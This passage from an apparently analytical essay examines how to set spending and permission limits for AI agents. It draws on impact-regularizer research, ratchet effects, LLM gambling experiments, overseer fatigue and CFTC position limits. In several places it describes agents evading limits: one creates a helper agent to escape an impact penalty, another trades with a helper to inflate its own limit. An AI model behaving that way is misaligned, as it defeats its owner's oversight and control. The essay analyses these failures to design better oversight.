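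Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explained why neither baseline is enough. Undoing an action is desirable when it was only a means to the task, like opening the door, but not when it was the task's goal, like saving the vase. Measuring from the beginning encourages both kinds of undoing, and measuring from the previous step encourages neither. Doing nothing isn't always a safe comparison either, since an agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will crash. Lindner and colleagues considered rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays finished, which would stop it from undoing its work but also give it a reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded that the field needed a new baseline.

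*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a short window as a compromise. The agent would plan several steps at once and compare the result with that of doing nothing over the same period. It would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but little reason to reverse a change from long ago, which people may have come to rely on. The penalty would still miss effects that appear after the window ends.

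This kind of penalty is analogous to a permission budget, but the two work differently. The penalty shapes what a learning agent tries to achieve and compares whole states of the world, while a spending limit blocks an action from outside and usually compares two numbers. In both cases, a moving reference value can hide how much has changed since the start. A reviewer who compares a $4,925 limit only with last month's $4,477 will see a 10% increase and overlook the $500 that the owner first agreed to.

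The counterparts to the other two failures are less exact. If component prices double through no action of the agent's, a $500 limit set beforehand buys half as many parts. The limit is then outdated, but it doesn't lead the agent to interfere with what other people do. Undoing could result from a rule that the agent may leave the warehouse with at most 200 more parts than it would have had without the agent. After buying 300 parts that the factory needs, the agent could comply by selling 100 of them.

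The same literature has tried to discourage accumulation. The attainable-utility measure is based on how well an agent could pursue a range of other goals, and in its usual form it penalizes gains in that ability as well as losses. Naiff and Goel point out that this discourages the agent from amassing power. The penalty can also hinder useful work, since an agent may need new abilities to do it. They also report earlier work showing that an agent can get around such a penalty by creating a second agent, because the measure covers only what the first one can do. An owner who limits how much money an agent may hold faces a similar risk if the agent can move the excess to a helper.

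This research hasn't become a standard control on the agents that companies now sell. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they depend on observing the state of the environment, and nobody can fully observe the environments where an advanced agent acts. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes up the attainable-utility idea but replaces the earlier papers' fixed penalty weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

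Tests of side effects now also cover language-model agents that use tools. According to *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), recent evaluations focus on calls that change something and treat a needless read as a wasted call at worst. Its own test includes cases where reading a piece of information is harmful because it can make a change the agent needs unavailable, and the agent can't undo that within the task. A budget that counted only purchases and edits would not count this harm.

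### Targets that rise with performance

Economists use "ratchet effect" for a different response to re-basing. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the use of current performance to help set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A factory manager who does well this year earns a higher reward but faces a harder target next year, so the manager may gain by holding back.

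A simple calculation shows how strong this can be. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of $1 for every dollar of profit above target and loses $1 for every dollar below it. Each month the target moves a fraction a of the way from its old value to the latest result, and the manager discounts future money at a rate i per month. An extra dollar of profit today brings $1 at once but raises every later target a little. If the arrangement continues indefinitely, the manager keeps

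i / (a + i)

of each extra dollar. With a = 50% and i = 1%, this is about two cents.

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who can't make a binding promise in advance not to use a firm's good results against it. The firm knows more than the planner about what it can produce, and every good result reveals some of that knowledge, so the firm underproduces to avoid more demanding terms later. The planner would do better if it could make that promise.

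*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial holding back in an experiment on firms and workers. Competition in the labour market nearly eliminated it, whether conditions favoured the firms or the workers. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret because tests in earlier studies can detect a ratchet effect where there is none, as *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows with a model.

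Raising an agent's limit allows it to do more, while raising its target requires it to do more, so the two create opposite incentives. An agent under the 5% rule can do more when its reference value rises, so it has a reason to push the value up. An agent whose owner raises its profit target after every good month has a reason to keep its results modest. An owner who does both gives the agent conflicting incentives and may struggle to tell from the accounts which one it is following. The economic studies are about people and firms, and they don't establish that a language-model agent would hold back in this way. That would depend partly on whether its training or instructions reward it across many months or only for the current task.

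Budgets based on past spending create the opposite habit, which is to spend money to keep getting it. Suppose the manufacturer sets each month's allowance at last month's spending plus 10%. If the agent spends $3,000 of a $5,000 allowance, it gets $3,300 next month. If it spends everything, it gets $5,500. Spending less therefore lowers next month's allowance by $2,200. If the agent always spends the maximum, its allowance again grows 9.8-fold in two years.

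Public budgets offer some evidence of a similar rush. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* that US federal procurement spending in the last week of the financial year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Information-technology projects bought at the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings. Agencies lose most unspent money when the year ends, which may explain the rush even if they aren't worried about next year's budget. An agent whose weekly allowance doesn't carry over would be in the same position.

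### Permissions that nobody withdraws

Spending appears on a bill, but access to a database or the right to restart a server can stay in place for years without costing anything the owner would notice. Security specialists call this buildup permission creep. People and programs gain new access as their work changes and keep the old access after they stop needing it.

Phone apps provide some of the clearest measurements over time. *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Xuetao Wei, Lorenzo Gomez and colleagues, 2012) tracked Android and its apps across successive versions. The apps tended to use more permissions over time, and a growing share of the popular ones requested permissions they didn't need. A year earlier, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues had examined 940 Android apps for *Android Permissions Demystified* and found that about a third requested more permissions than they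 needed. They attributed this partly to poor documentation, which left developers unsure which permissions a feature required. Unsure developers had a reason to request too many, since a missing permission broke the app and an extra one did no visible harm.

Similarly, the US Interior Department's inspector general reported in a 2023 audit that the department hadn't promptly disabled unused accounts or enforced its password age limits. This left more than 6,000 additional active accounts open to attack.

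Security vendors publish much higher numbers. Palo Alto Networks reported in 2022 that 99% of the cloud users, roles and services it examined had permissions left unused for 60 days. The company sells products that address the problem, and under its 60-day threshold, someone who uses a permission only to run a quarterly report counts as having excessive access. The phone studies and the federal audit are better evidence, though none of this data comes from AI agents.

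The same pattern probably holds for agents. If the owner removes a permission the agent needs, a task fails and somebody complains the same day, but an unnecessary permission goes unnoticed until the agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it. With money, Cloudflare's one-time additions avoid part of this problem, and an owner can do the same with access by granting it for a single task.

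Each extra permission also matters more when an agent already has many. Ten permissions form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and some pairs are dangerous even though each permission is harmless on its own. The manufacturer might let its agent read customer records in March to check addresses, then let it send email to suppliers in November. The second decision looks as small as the first, but the agent can now send the customer records to anyone.

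## Whether agents and their overseers take more risk after success

An agent can take more risk without ever reaching its limit. Under a $500 limit, the manufacturer's agent might place $150 orders for months and then, after a run of profitable trades, start placing $450 orders, tripling the amount it risks on each one. An owner who read every order in January may also have stopped by June because nothing had gone wrong. If these changes are common, a limit that rises with the agent's holdings will loosen just as the agent and its owner become less careful.

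### People who have just won

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) ran experiments with real money and found that people took more risk after a gain. They called this the house-money effect, after gamblers who treat their winnings as the casino's money. *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* recounts that losing mostly made people more cautious, but Thaler and Johnson found that people who had lost were especially drawn to bets that gave them a chance to break even.

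The house-money effect means that someone who has just won $100 takes more risk than an equally rich person who hasn't. A larger bet after a win isn't enough to show this effect, because a bettor who always stakes 5% of their money also bets more dollars after winning, as Kelly's constant-share rule recommends.

Later evidence is mixed. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* examined the records of individual horse-race bettors and found that they made riskier bets after gains, mostly with their winnings, and safer ones after losses. But Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck (2025), in *Do casinos pay their customers to become risk-averse?*, note that experiments comparing house money with people's own money have had conflicting results.

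*Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) tested whether being paid their winnings changes how much risk people take. Its 203 participants could bet up to €2 on each of four throws of a die, and one number in six paid seven times the stake. After the third throw, the experimenters paid some participants their earnings and left the others' on paper. Among participants who were ahead, those with unpaid gains bet 22 cents more on the last throw than those who had been paid, but almost never bet more than they had won. In two further experiments, the bets did not offer a small chance of a large win, and payment made no significant difference.

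The manufacturer's agent keeps its profits in its own account, much like the participants whose gains stayed on paper. If software behaved as people do, regularly withdrawing those profits would make the agent more cautious as well as reduce its funds. But even the human evidence gives little reason to expect this effect when the agent buys components, because those purchases aren't long-shot bets.

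### Six language models at a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a slot machine, starting each game with $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the expected loss was 10 cents per dollar bet and the best decision was to stop immediately. In half of the games, every bet was $10. In the other half, the model could choose a new bet each round, in whole dollars from $5 to $100. A game ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, under 32 versions of the prompt.

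| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free choice | Average bet with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets than when bets were fixed. When it chose, GPT-4.1-mini bet just over $10 on average, but it played about three times as many rounds.

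These figures alone don't show that winning or losing changed the models' behaviour. It takes at least ten losses to lose $100 at $10 a bet, but only one if the model may bet $100 at once. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a large first bet, before it had won or lost anything.

Lee and colleagues therefore also tracked each bet as a share of the balance. When bet size was a free choice, the share rose by an average of 28% after a win and 58% after a loss. When bets were fixed at $10, the share couldn't rise after a win, and it rose by 10% after a loss.

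Both averages overstate the trend because they count any fall as zero. A model that raised its share by half after one win and cut it by half after the next would score 25%, even though it ended up betting a smaller share than it began with. Part of the rise after losses also comes from the shrinking balance. A model with $100 that loses a $30 bet and then bets $30 again has gone from betting 30% of its balance to betting 43%. A win increases the balance, so a model that starts with $100 and has $140 after winning a $20 bet must bet more than $28 next to raise its share. The 28% average after wins is therefore better evidence that the models sometimes became bolder, even though it is the smaller figure.

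Some of the models' explanations also resembled the house-money effect. After GPT-4o-mini doubled its starting balance to $200 in a related investment game, it set a target of at least $500 to provide a buffer for later rounds. In five of the six models, references to winning back losses were more frequent with free choice.

The prompts encouraged some of this risk-taking. Lee and colleagues added up to five elements to the basic prompt, including a request that the model set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward and a hint that a hidden pattern might exist. Across four of the models, the bankruptcy rate with free choice rose from 11.5% with none of these additions to 59% with all five.

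### The cap and the freedom to bet again

The larger possible bets and the freedom to choose the amount could each explain the bankruptcies, so Lee and colleagues ran a control that gave three of the models the same maximum bet in both kinds of game. In one kind, the model had to bet the maximum every round or stop, while in the other it could bet any amount up to the maximum. The prompts included all five additions. The table shows the average share of games that ended in bankruptcy.

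| Maximum bet | Must bet the maximum | May bet less |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| $30 | 4.7% | 42.0% |
| $50 | 33.3% | 55.3% |
| $70 | 7.3% | 52.7% |

Models that could choose their bet size went bankrupt more often at every maximum bet than models that had to bet the maximum or nothing, even though they bet less per round. Much of the difference came from whether they kept playing. When GPT-4o-mini had to bet $70 or nothing, it bet in only 36% of games and never bet again after a first loss. When it could choose the amount, it bet in every game, always bet again after a first loss, and averaged about $21 a bet. Gemini played every game under both rules when the maximum was $70, but its bankruptcy rate still rose from 20% with fixed bets to 62% when it could choose. With the basic prompt, however, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any maximum.

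A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B loosened the betting rules one at a time. When the experimenters set a $70 bet, the model went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it chose a bet once and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5%. When it could choose a new bet each round, still up to $70, it went bankrupt in 85% and played about 16 rounds instead of one or two. When the maximum was raised to $100, the rate was 80%.

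For this model, the freedom to revise the bet after a loss mattered far more than the size of the cap. But the caps compared, $70 and $100, are both very large for a player with $100. In the control, raising a smaller cap from $10 to $30 increased the bankruptcy rate with free choice from 10% to 42%. In the investment game, which offered three losing gambles and a safe exit, Lee and colleagues found the cap to be the strongest influence on bankruptcy.

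A cap on each action works best when it is small compared with the balance, and it needs a second limit on how often the agent can try again. Unlike a percentage limit, a fixed limit lets a losing agent stake a growing share of what it has left, and many of these models moved in that direction.

Instructions were less dependable. In another test with bets up to $70, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. When the models could choose their bets, this cut Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2%, but LLaMA's fell only from 82% to 47%.

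All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may handle a losing game better. But more capable models aren't necessarily more cautious. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) simulated trading in three large technology stocks in early 2024. GPT-5, Grok-4 and two other large models earned about 30% on average, with a worst fall from a peak of about 12%. Two smaller models earned less than 4%, and their worst falls were under 2.5%. The larger models' bigger falls may just come from holding more stock.

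In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) gave models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reports on how risk controls had changed their simulated trades. The reports improved some models' calibration and other models' returns. Xue also tested a trading rule that cuts positions after losses and enlarges them modestly after steady gains, so a developer can deliberately build a response to success into an agent.

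These experiments measure overall trading behaviour. A direct test of the house-money effect would give the same agent the same balance and opportunity twice, once after a win and once after a deposit.

### Two fleets of trading agents

A much larger record is evidence against a general drift toward more risk after gains. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed two fleets of agents that their own company ran between February and August 2026. The first fleet traded for 21 days with 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency. The second had between 500 and 599 agents, with about a hundred active at a time. Most of its accounts were simulated, starting with $10,000 and trading at live market prices. The findings on position size come from the second fleet.

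Its agents traded with leverage. At five times leverage, $1,000 controls a $5,000 position, so a 1% fall in price costs $50, or 5% of the $1,000. If losses use up nearly all of that money, the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation.

Each user set a risk slider from 1 to 5, and each step up added an average of 0.425 to the leverage the agent chose. When a user specified a leverage in the written instructions, the agent followed it closely. Barton and colleagues report that nothing else they measured, including recent profit and loss, had a comparable effect on sizing.

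This is good evidence against a strong house-money effect in these agents. A weak one remains possible, since Barton and colleagues give no separate figure for recent profit. The fleet also had too little success to show how an agent behaves after a long winning streak. In one week in August, only 15% of active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the human traders in a comparison group. And if a user moved the slider up after a good week, the extra risk would appear in the data as an effect of the slider, even though success had prompted it.

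The slot-machine players had no slider. Their prompts listed the results so far and asked for a new bet each round. A plausible explanation for the difference between the two studies is that a model reacts to recent results when it has no other guidance on how much to stake, and mostly follows a number when a user provides one.

Following a fixed number is also dangerous, because the same setting doesn't always carry the same risk. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving in the previous 24 hours.

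| Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Positions liquidated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.49% | 5 | 2.2% |
| 0.70% | 5 | 4.6% |
| 0.94% | 5 | 3.9% |
| 1.22% | 5 | 3.6% |
| 1.75% | 5 | 4.3% |

Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the wildest group as in the calmest, but median leverage was 5 in every group. At that leverage, a typical hourly move changed the money behind a position by about 1.5% in the calmest group and nearly 9% in the wildest. An agent in the wildest group would have needed leverage of about 0.9 to keep the swings as small as in the calmest. The agents also took larger positions in the wilder markets, with a median of $5,000 compared with $3,500. The liquidation rate was about six times as high in the wildest group as in the calmest, though it didn't rise steadily with volatility. Real accounts would probably have done worse, because the simulation liquidated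 positions later than the exchange would have.

The manufacturer's limits have the same weakness. A $500 order for standard bearings carries a different risk from a $500 order for a metal whose price swings daily, but the two orders count the same under both the fixed limit and the 5% limit.

Most of the liquidations traced back to choices that users made at the start. Agents that followed price momentum at the highest trading frequency held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the 205 liquidations. Momentum agents trading at lower frequencies had none in 411 positions. Barton and colleagues also tried making agents state how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but this didn't change how much they staked. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation more often than those without one (5.8% against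 1.2%). Barton and colleagues attribute this to the more aggressive agents being the ones that stated the distance.

### Overseers who stop checking

People get used to an agent that works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users at the time had to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

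Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That may well be right, but the figures compare people by how long they have used the product, not by how well it has worked for them. People who distrusted the agent may have quit long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who stayed.

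Monitoring an agent instead of approving each action also suits programming better than payments, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. An owner who notices a $5,000 payment to a fake supplier a minute after the agent sends it may never get the money back. Owners who move from approval to monitoring therefore need a tighter cap on payments than on edits.

Step-by-step approval can also fail. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a controlled study, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

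The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an owner would. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss. Each harmless request may have led the testers to expect another, although boredom or tiredness would produce the same pattern.

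Claude Code users approve whole plans less readily, rejecting 39% of them. People seem to pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones, which is an argument for letting some limits scale. Suppose the manufacturer treats $500 as a soft limit and reviews every order above it. With $10,000 in the account, that might mean one review a week. If the business grows tenfold and the limit stays at $500, there might be twenty reviews a day, and the owner will soon approve orders without reading them. A higher threshold could then catch more bad orders, as long as a separate hard limit still blocks the largest ones.

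A user's approval habit can also become a rule for the agent. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in based on the user's past decisions. In tests with a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, the agent asked less often and skipped review of low-risk plans, though files that affect security still required a check. This is a live limit with the approval rate as its reference value, and it can ratchet upward because a user who sees fewer requests has fewer chances to refuse one. The approval rate is also an uncertain measure of trust. Claude Code users approve requests even more often than *Hedwig*'s simulated user did, and the testers who approved dangerous commands did so out of habit.

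### What a clean record can establish

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has made 300 purchases without a failure, and the owner is considering a rise in the limit from $500 to $5,000. If each purchase had a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the chance of 300 clean purchases in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 purchases without a failure rule out failure rates of 1% or more, but not rates slightly below that. In general, the highest failure rate still compatible with n actions without a failure is about 3/n.

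A failure rate near 1% may be tolerable for $500 purchases, because even if each failure loses the whole payment, the average loss is about $5 per purchase. For $5,000 purchases, the average loss is $50. To keep it at $5, the owner would need evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 purchases without a failure. The record has to grow in proportion to the limit. A percentage limit can rise without a longer record. If the owner deposits another $90,000, the 5% limit rises from $500 to $5,000 the same day, with no new evidence about the agent's failure rate.

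Luck matters more when many agents can earn higher limits. If 1,000 owners each ran an agent that fails on 1% of purchases, about 49 of them would see no failures in 300 purchases. If those 49 owners then raised their agents' limits, the agents with higher limits would be no safer than the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the owner notices every failure and that each purchase is an independent test. If the owner catches only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean purchases are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. Three hundred orders of the same bearings from the same supplier show that the agent can place that order, but they are little evidence of its judgement with an unfamiliar supplier. If the agent's developer replaces the underlying model, part of the record comes from software that the agent no longer uses.

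Conditions can also change. In the fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, 0.7% of positions in the calmest markets ended in liquidation. If positions failed independently, an owner would have about a 50% chance of seeing no liquidations in 100 of these positions. If the market then became as volatile as the wildest in the study, the owner should expect about four liquidations in the next 100.

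A clean record on $500 orders is even weaker evidence about $5,000 orders. Fraudsters have more to gain from a larger order, suppliers may offer different terms, and the order itself may move the price. A hard limit also keeps the owner from seeing what the agent would do with more freedom, although a log of blocked orders would help. If the agent has been trying to place $5,000 orders with unknown sellers, its record is clean only because the limit blocked them.

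Still, people rightly earn trust through track records. A new employee starts with small purchases and gets a larger allowance after handling them well. An owner who ignored experience would have to rely on the developer's promises or a general impression of the technology, which are worse guides to how this agent handles these suppliers. Excessive caution also has drawbacks. Anthropic argues that people currently give its models less latitude than the models can handle. Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent really has improved, it is correct to relax its limits somewhat.

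A clean record can also be strong evidence that an agent doesn't fail often. Suppose the owner thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.1% are equally likely. After 300 clean purchases, the probability of the worse rate drops from 50% to about 6%. But if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.01%, the same record lowers it only from 50% to 43%. Detecting an agent that fails rarely takes far longer, and with large payments a rare failure can be expensive enough to matter.

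The owner can get more relevant evidence by allowing a few $5,000 orders and checking each one before payment. Ten of these would show how the agent deals with larger suppliers and whether its orders move the price, which another thousand $500 orders might never show. But ten orders without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 26%.

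## What financial regulators tie their limits to

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, limits how many futures contracts a speculator may hold. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a set amount of a commodity at an agreed price in a later month. According to the CFTC's *Position Limits for Futures and Swaps* (2011), Congress first authorised such limits in 1936, after studies found that large speculative positions in grain could make prices erratic even when nobody meant to manipulate the market.

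Financial regulators tie their limits to the size of the market, so a fund worth $10 million and a fund worth $10 billion may each hold up to 11,900 cotton contracts. One contract covers 50,000 pounds, so at 70 cents a pound the limit allows about $417 million of cotton. This protects the market from the trader but does little to protect the trader. The smaller fund would probably run out of money for the required deposits before reaching the limit, and it could ruin itself without breaking the rule.

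### How the CFTC calculates a limit

The CFTC's rule *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021) covers 25 commodities. Each has a limit for the spot month, the period just before a contract expires, when its holder may have to deliver or accept the commodity. Except for some natural gas contracts, these limits are at or below 25% of estimated deliverable supply, the amount sellers could deliver under the contract.

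The main danger in that period is a squeeze. If one trader holds contracts to buy more cotton than the sellers can find, the sellers have to pay that trader almost any price to get out of their contracts. The CFTC reasons that a trader holding contracts for a quarter of the supply or less would find a squeeze difficult, and might not earn enough from it to cover the cost of building and selling the position.

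Many of the limits are well below a quarter of deliverable supply. The exchange estimated the deliverable supply of corn at 13,020 contracts. A quarter of that is 3,255, but the limit is 1,200. Some limits also tighten as delivery approaches. A trader in live cattle may hold up to 600 contracts at the start of the spot month, then 300, then 200.

Nine older farm contracts have limits for the other months too. These use open interest, the number of contracts outstanding:

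L = 10% of the first 50,000 contracts + 2.5% of the rest

The CFTC set its cotton position limit from open interest, which peaked at 324,952 contracts in 2019. It added 10% of the first 50,000 contracts (5,000) to 2.5% of the remaining 274,952 (about 6,874) and rounded the total of 11,874 up to 11,900. This limit covers all delivery months together. In around 25 letters, the cotton industry asked for a lower limit on any single month, and the CFTC set that at half, or 5,950.

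| Open interest | Limit before rounding | Limit as a share of open interest |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 6.3% |
| 324,952 (cotton, 2019) | 11,874 | 3.7% |
| 649,904 (twice as much) | 19,998 | 3.1% |

If the cotton market doubled, the formula would raise the limit by only 68%. An owner could use the same kind of formula for an agent's holdings. A limit of 5% on the first $10,000 and 1% on everything above it would allow $500 at $10,000 in holdings and $1,400 at $100,000, where a flat 5% limit would allow $5,000.

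The CFTC generally adds together all the positions a person controls or owns a stake of 10% or more in, so a trader can't multiply the limit by opening more accounts. A similar rule would keep an agent from multiplying a market-based limit by creating helpers. Natural gas positions aren't fully aggregated, so a trader may hold 2,000 cash-settled contracts on each of three exchanges, 2,000 more in private swaps and 2,000 contracts for physical delivery, for a total of 10,000.

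### Numbers that wait for a decision

The CFTC publishes the formula's results as fixed numbers and has no timetable for updating them. To change one, it has to propose an amendment and invite public comment. Before the 2020 rule, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the corn limits were 600 contracts in the spot month and 33,000 in other months. They are now 1,200 and 57,800. The CFTC's web page *Position Limits for Derivatives* still lists the levels adopted in 2020.

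The 2011 rule, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), required exchanges to submit new supply estimates every year for farm products and every two years for metals and energy. The CFTC would then issue new spot-month limits. For the newer commodities, it would also recalculate the limits for other months every two years, using average open interest over the last 12 or 24 months, whichever was higher. The nine older farm contracts had fixed limits with no scheduled revision.

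Because the formula uses the higher of the latest year's average and the two-year average, the limit rises in full after a year of growth but falls only partway after a year of decline. Suppose open interest averages 200,000 contracts in the first year and 100,000 in the second. The two-year average of 150,000 applies, and the 2011 formula, which applied the 10% rate only to the first 25,000 contracts, gives a limit of 5,625. The latest year alone would have given 4,375. If the market grows from 100,000 to 200,000 instead, the latest year applies and the limit is 6,875. Two consecutive years at 100,000 would bring the limit down to 4,375.

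This schedule never produced a new limit. In September 2012 a federal court threw out most of the rule, in a dispute over whether the CFTC had correctly interpreted its duty to impose limits at all. The fixed numbers for the nine farm contracts stayed in force until the 2020 rule.

That rule dropped the timetable, so exchanges now have to submit supply estimates only when the CFTC asks. The agency relies on the exchanges for quick changes, since each must set its own limit at or below the federal one and can adjust it much faster than the government can. The CFTC argues that the federal ceiling should leave exchanges enough room to respond to changing conditions.

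The Chicago exchange already had a limit of this kind for wheat. In the last five trading days of the May contract, the limit depended on how much deliverable wheat the exchange had reported shortly before deliveries began.

| Deliverable supply (contracts) | Limit (contracts) |
|---|---|
| 2,400 or more | 600 |
| 2,000 to 2,399 | 500 |
| 1,600 to 1,999 | 400 |
| 1,200 to 1,599 | 300 |
| Below 1,200 | 220 |

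In each of the first four rows, the limit is a quarter of the smallest supply in that row, so it falls after a poor harvest without anyone having to decide to lower it. But the limit stops falling at 220 contracts, so a trader may hold more than a quarter of the supply when it drops below 880, which is also when a squeeze would be easiest.

Exchanges are free to set limits below the federal ones, but they don't always do so. After the 2011 rule, CME Group's *New Single- and All-Month Position Limits in CBOT Grain and Oilseed Products* announced a plan to set the company's agricultural position limits equal to the new federal ones.

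### Can traders push up a limit tied to the market?

The National Grain and Feed Association raised a more basic objection to using open interest. When trading grows, the limit rises. Traders can then hold more contracts, which increases open interest and raises the limit again. The CFTC replied in part that its limits don't rise automatically, so someone has to approve each increase.

If the limit updated automatically, the strength of the loop would depend on how many traders were at the limit. Suppose ten traders always hold the maximum, and open interest grows by 10,000 contracts for some other reason. A limit of 2.5% of open interest then rises by 250. The ten traders can each add 250 contracts, or 2,500 in total, which raises the limit by another 62 or so. Each round is a quarter of the one before, so total growth comes to about 13,300 contracts. With 40 such traders, the rounds wouldn't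 shrink, and the limit could keep rising for as long as others were willing to take the opposite side.

A single agent can do something similar in a small market. In the running example, the manufacturer's agent may commit 1% of the components' daily turnover, or $500. If it sells parts to a helper and buys them back until turnover has grown by $10,000, its limit rises by $100. Tying a limit to an external measure therefore keeps the agent from raising it only if the agent can't change that measure.

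### Limits that rose and limits that didn't fall

By 2020 the old numbers were badly out of date, and some of the supply estimates behind the spot-month limits were decades old. In cotton, a limit of 5,000 contracts equalled 3.1% of peak open interest in 2011 but only 1.5% by 2019, because the market had doubled. The CFTC used new data and applied the 10% rate to the first 50,000 contracts instead of the first 25,000, which raised each limit by up to 1,875 contracts.

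For three of the nine farm contracts, the new calculation gave a lower number than the old limit, and the CFTC kept the old limit.

| Contract | Old limit | Formula result in 2020 | Limit adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oats | 2,000 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Minneapolis spring wheat | 12,000 | 5,700 | 12,000 |
| Kansas City winter wheat | 12,000 | 11,900 | 12,000 |

It raised the other six. The agency argued that the three existing limits had worked well and that cutting them could drive away traders whom farmers and merchants need on the other side of their deals. In wheat, it also wanted to keep the limits equal for two closely related contracts. These arguments are reasonable, but the oats limit equalled about 13% of open interest in 2009 and now equals about 29% of the open interest used in the new calculation. If every revision leaves limits unchanged when markets shrink, the limits will rise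 over time and never fall, even though the formula allows for both.

### Soft limits and hedging

For the 16 commodities that came under federal limits for the first time in 2020, the federal limit applies only in the spot month. In other months, an exchange may set its own hard limit or use an accountability level. A trader may exceed an accountability level, but the exchange can then ask for an explanation and order the trader to stop adding to the position or to reduce it.

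The CFTC considers accountability levels especially effective because an exchange can set them lower than it would set a hard limit. The exchange can then question traders earlier, and a trader with a good reason can continue.

Critics called accountability levels voluntary and pointed out that exchanges earn money from trading, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy also cited recent failures. The CFTC took these to be a 2011 case in which it accused Kraft of manipulating wheat prices, and the fall of oil futures below zero in April 2020. The CFTC answered that the wheat contract had no accountability level in 2011 and that the institute hadn't explained how accountability had failed in oil. This reply weakens the critics' examples but doesn't show that the levels work, a claim the CFTC based mainly on its decades of experience overseeing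 them.

At JPMorgan, breaches of soft limits also led to discussions while the traders carried on trading. The reviewers worked for the same bank as the traders. An exchange is more independent because it is a separate organisation, though it has interests of its own.

The most important exemption from hard limits is for hedging. A merchant who has bought a billion pounds of cotton will lose money if the price falls before they sell the cotton. Selling 20,000 futures contracts offsets that risk, because the position gains value when the price of cotton falls. The position is far above the 11,900-contract limit, but it makes the merchant safer. To qualify, a hedge must stand in for a deal in the physical commodity, make economic sense as a way of reducing price risk, and arise from a possible change in the value of something the firm owns, owes or provides, or expects to.

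A merchant could claim that it "expects to" do nearly any amount of business, so it can use the CFTC's standard exemption for expected trading only up to 12 months' worth of purchases or sales. The CFTC sets no such restriction on a mill that hedges its future needs, because the mill's machines can process only so much cotton.

Other kinds of hedge need individual approval. An exchange can grant it, and the CFTC then has ten business days to object, or two if the need was sudden. According to the CFTC's web page, a firm with an unforeseen need may exceed the federal limit before applying, as long as it applies within five business days. If the CFTC refuses, a firm that applied in good faith must reduce its position but hasn't broken the rule.

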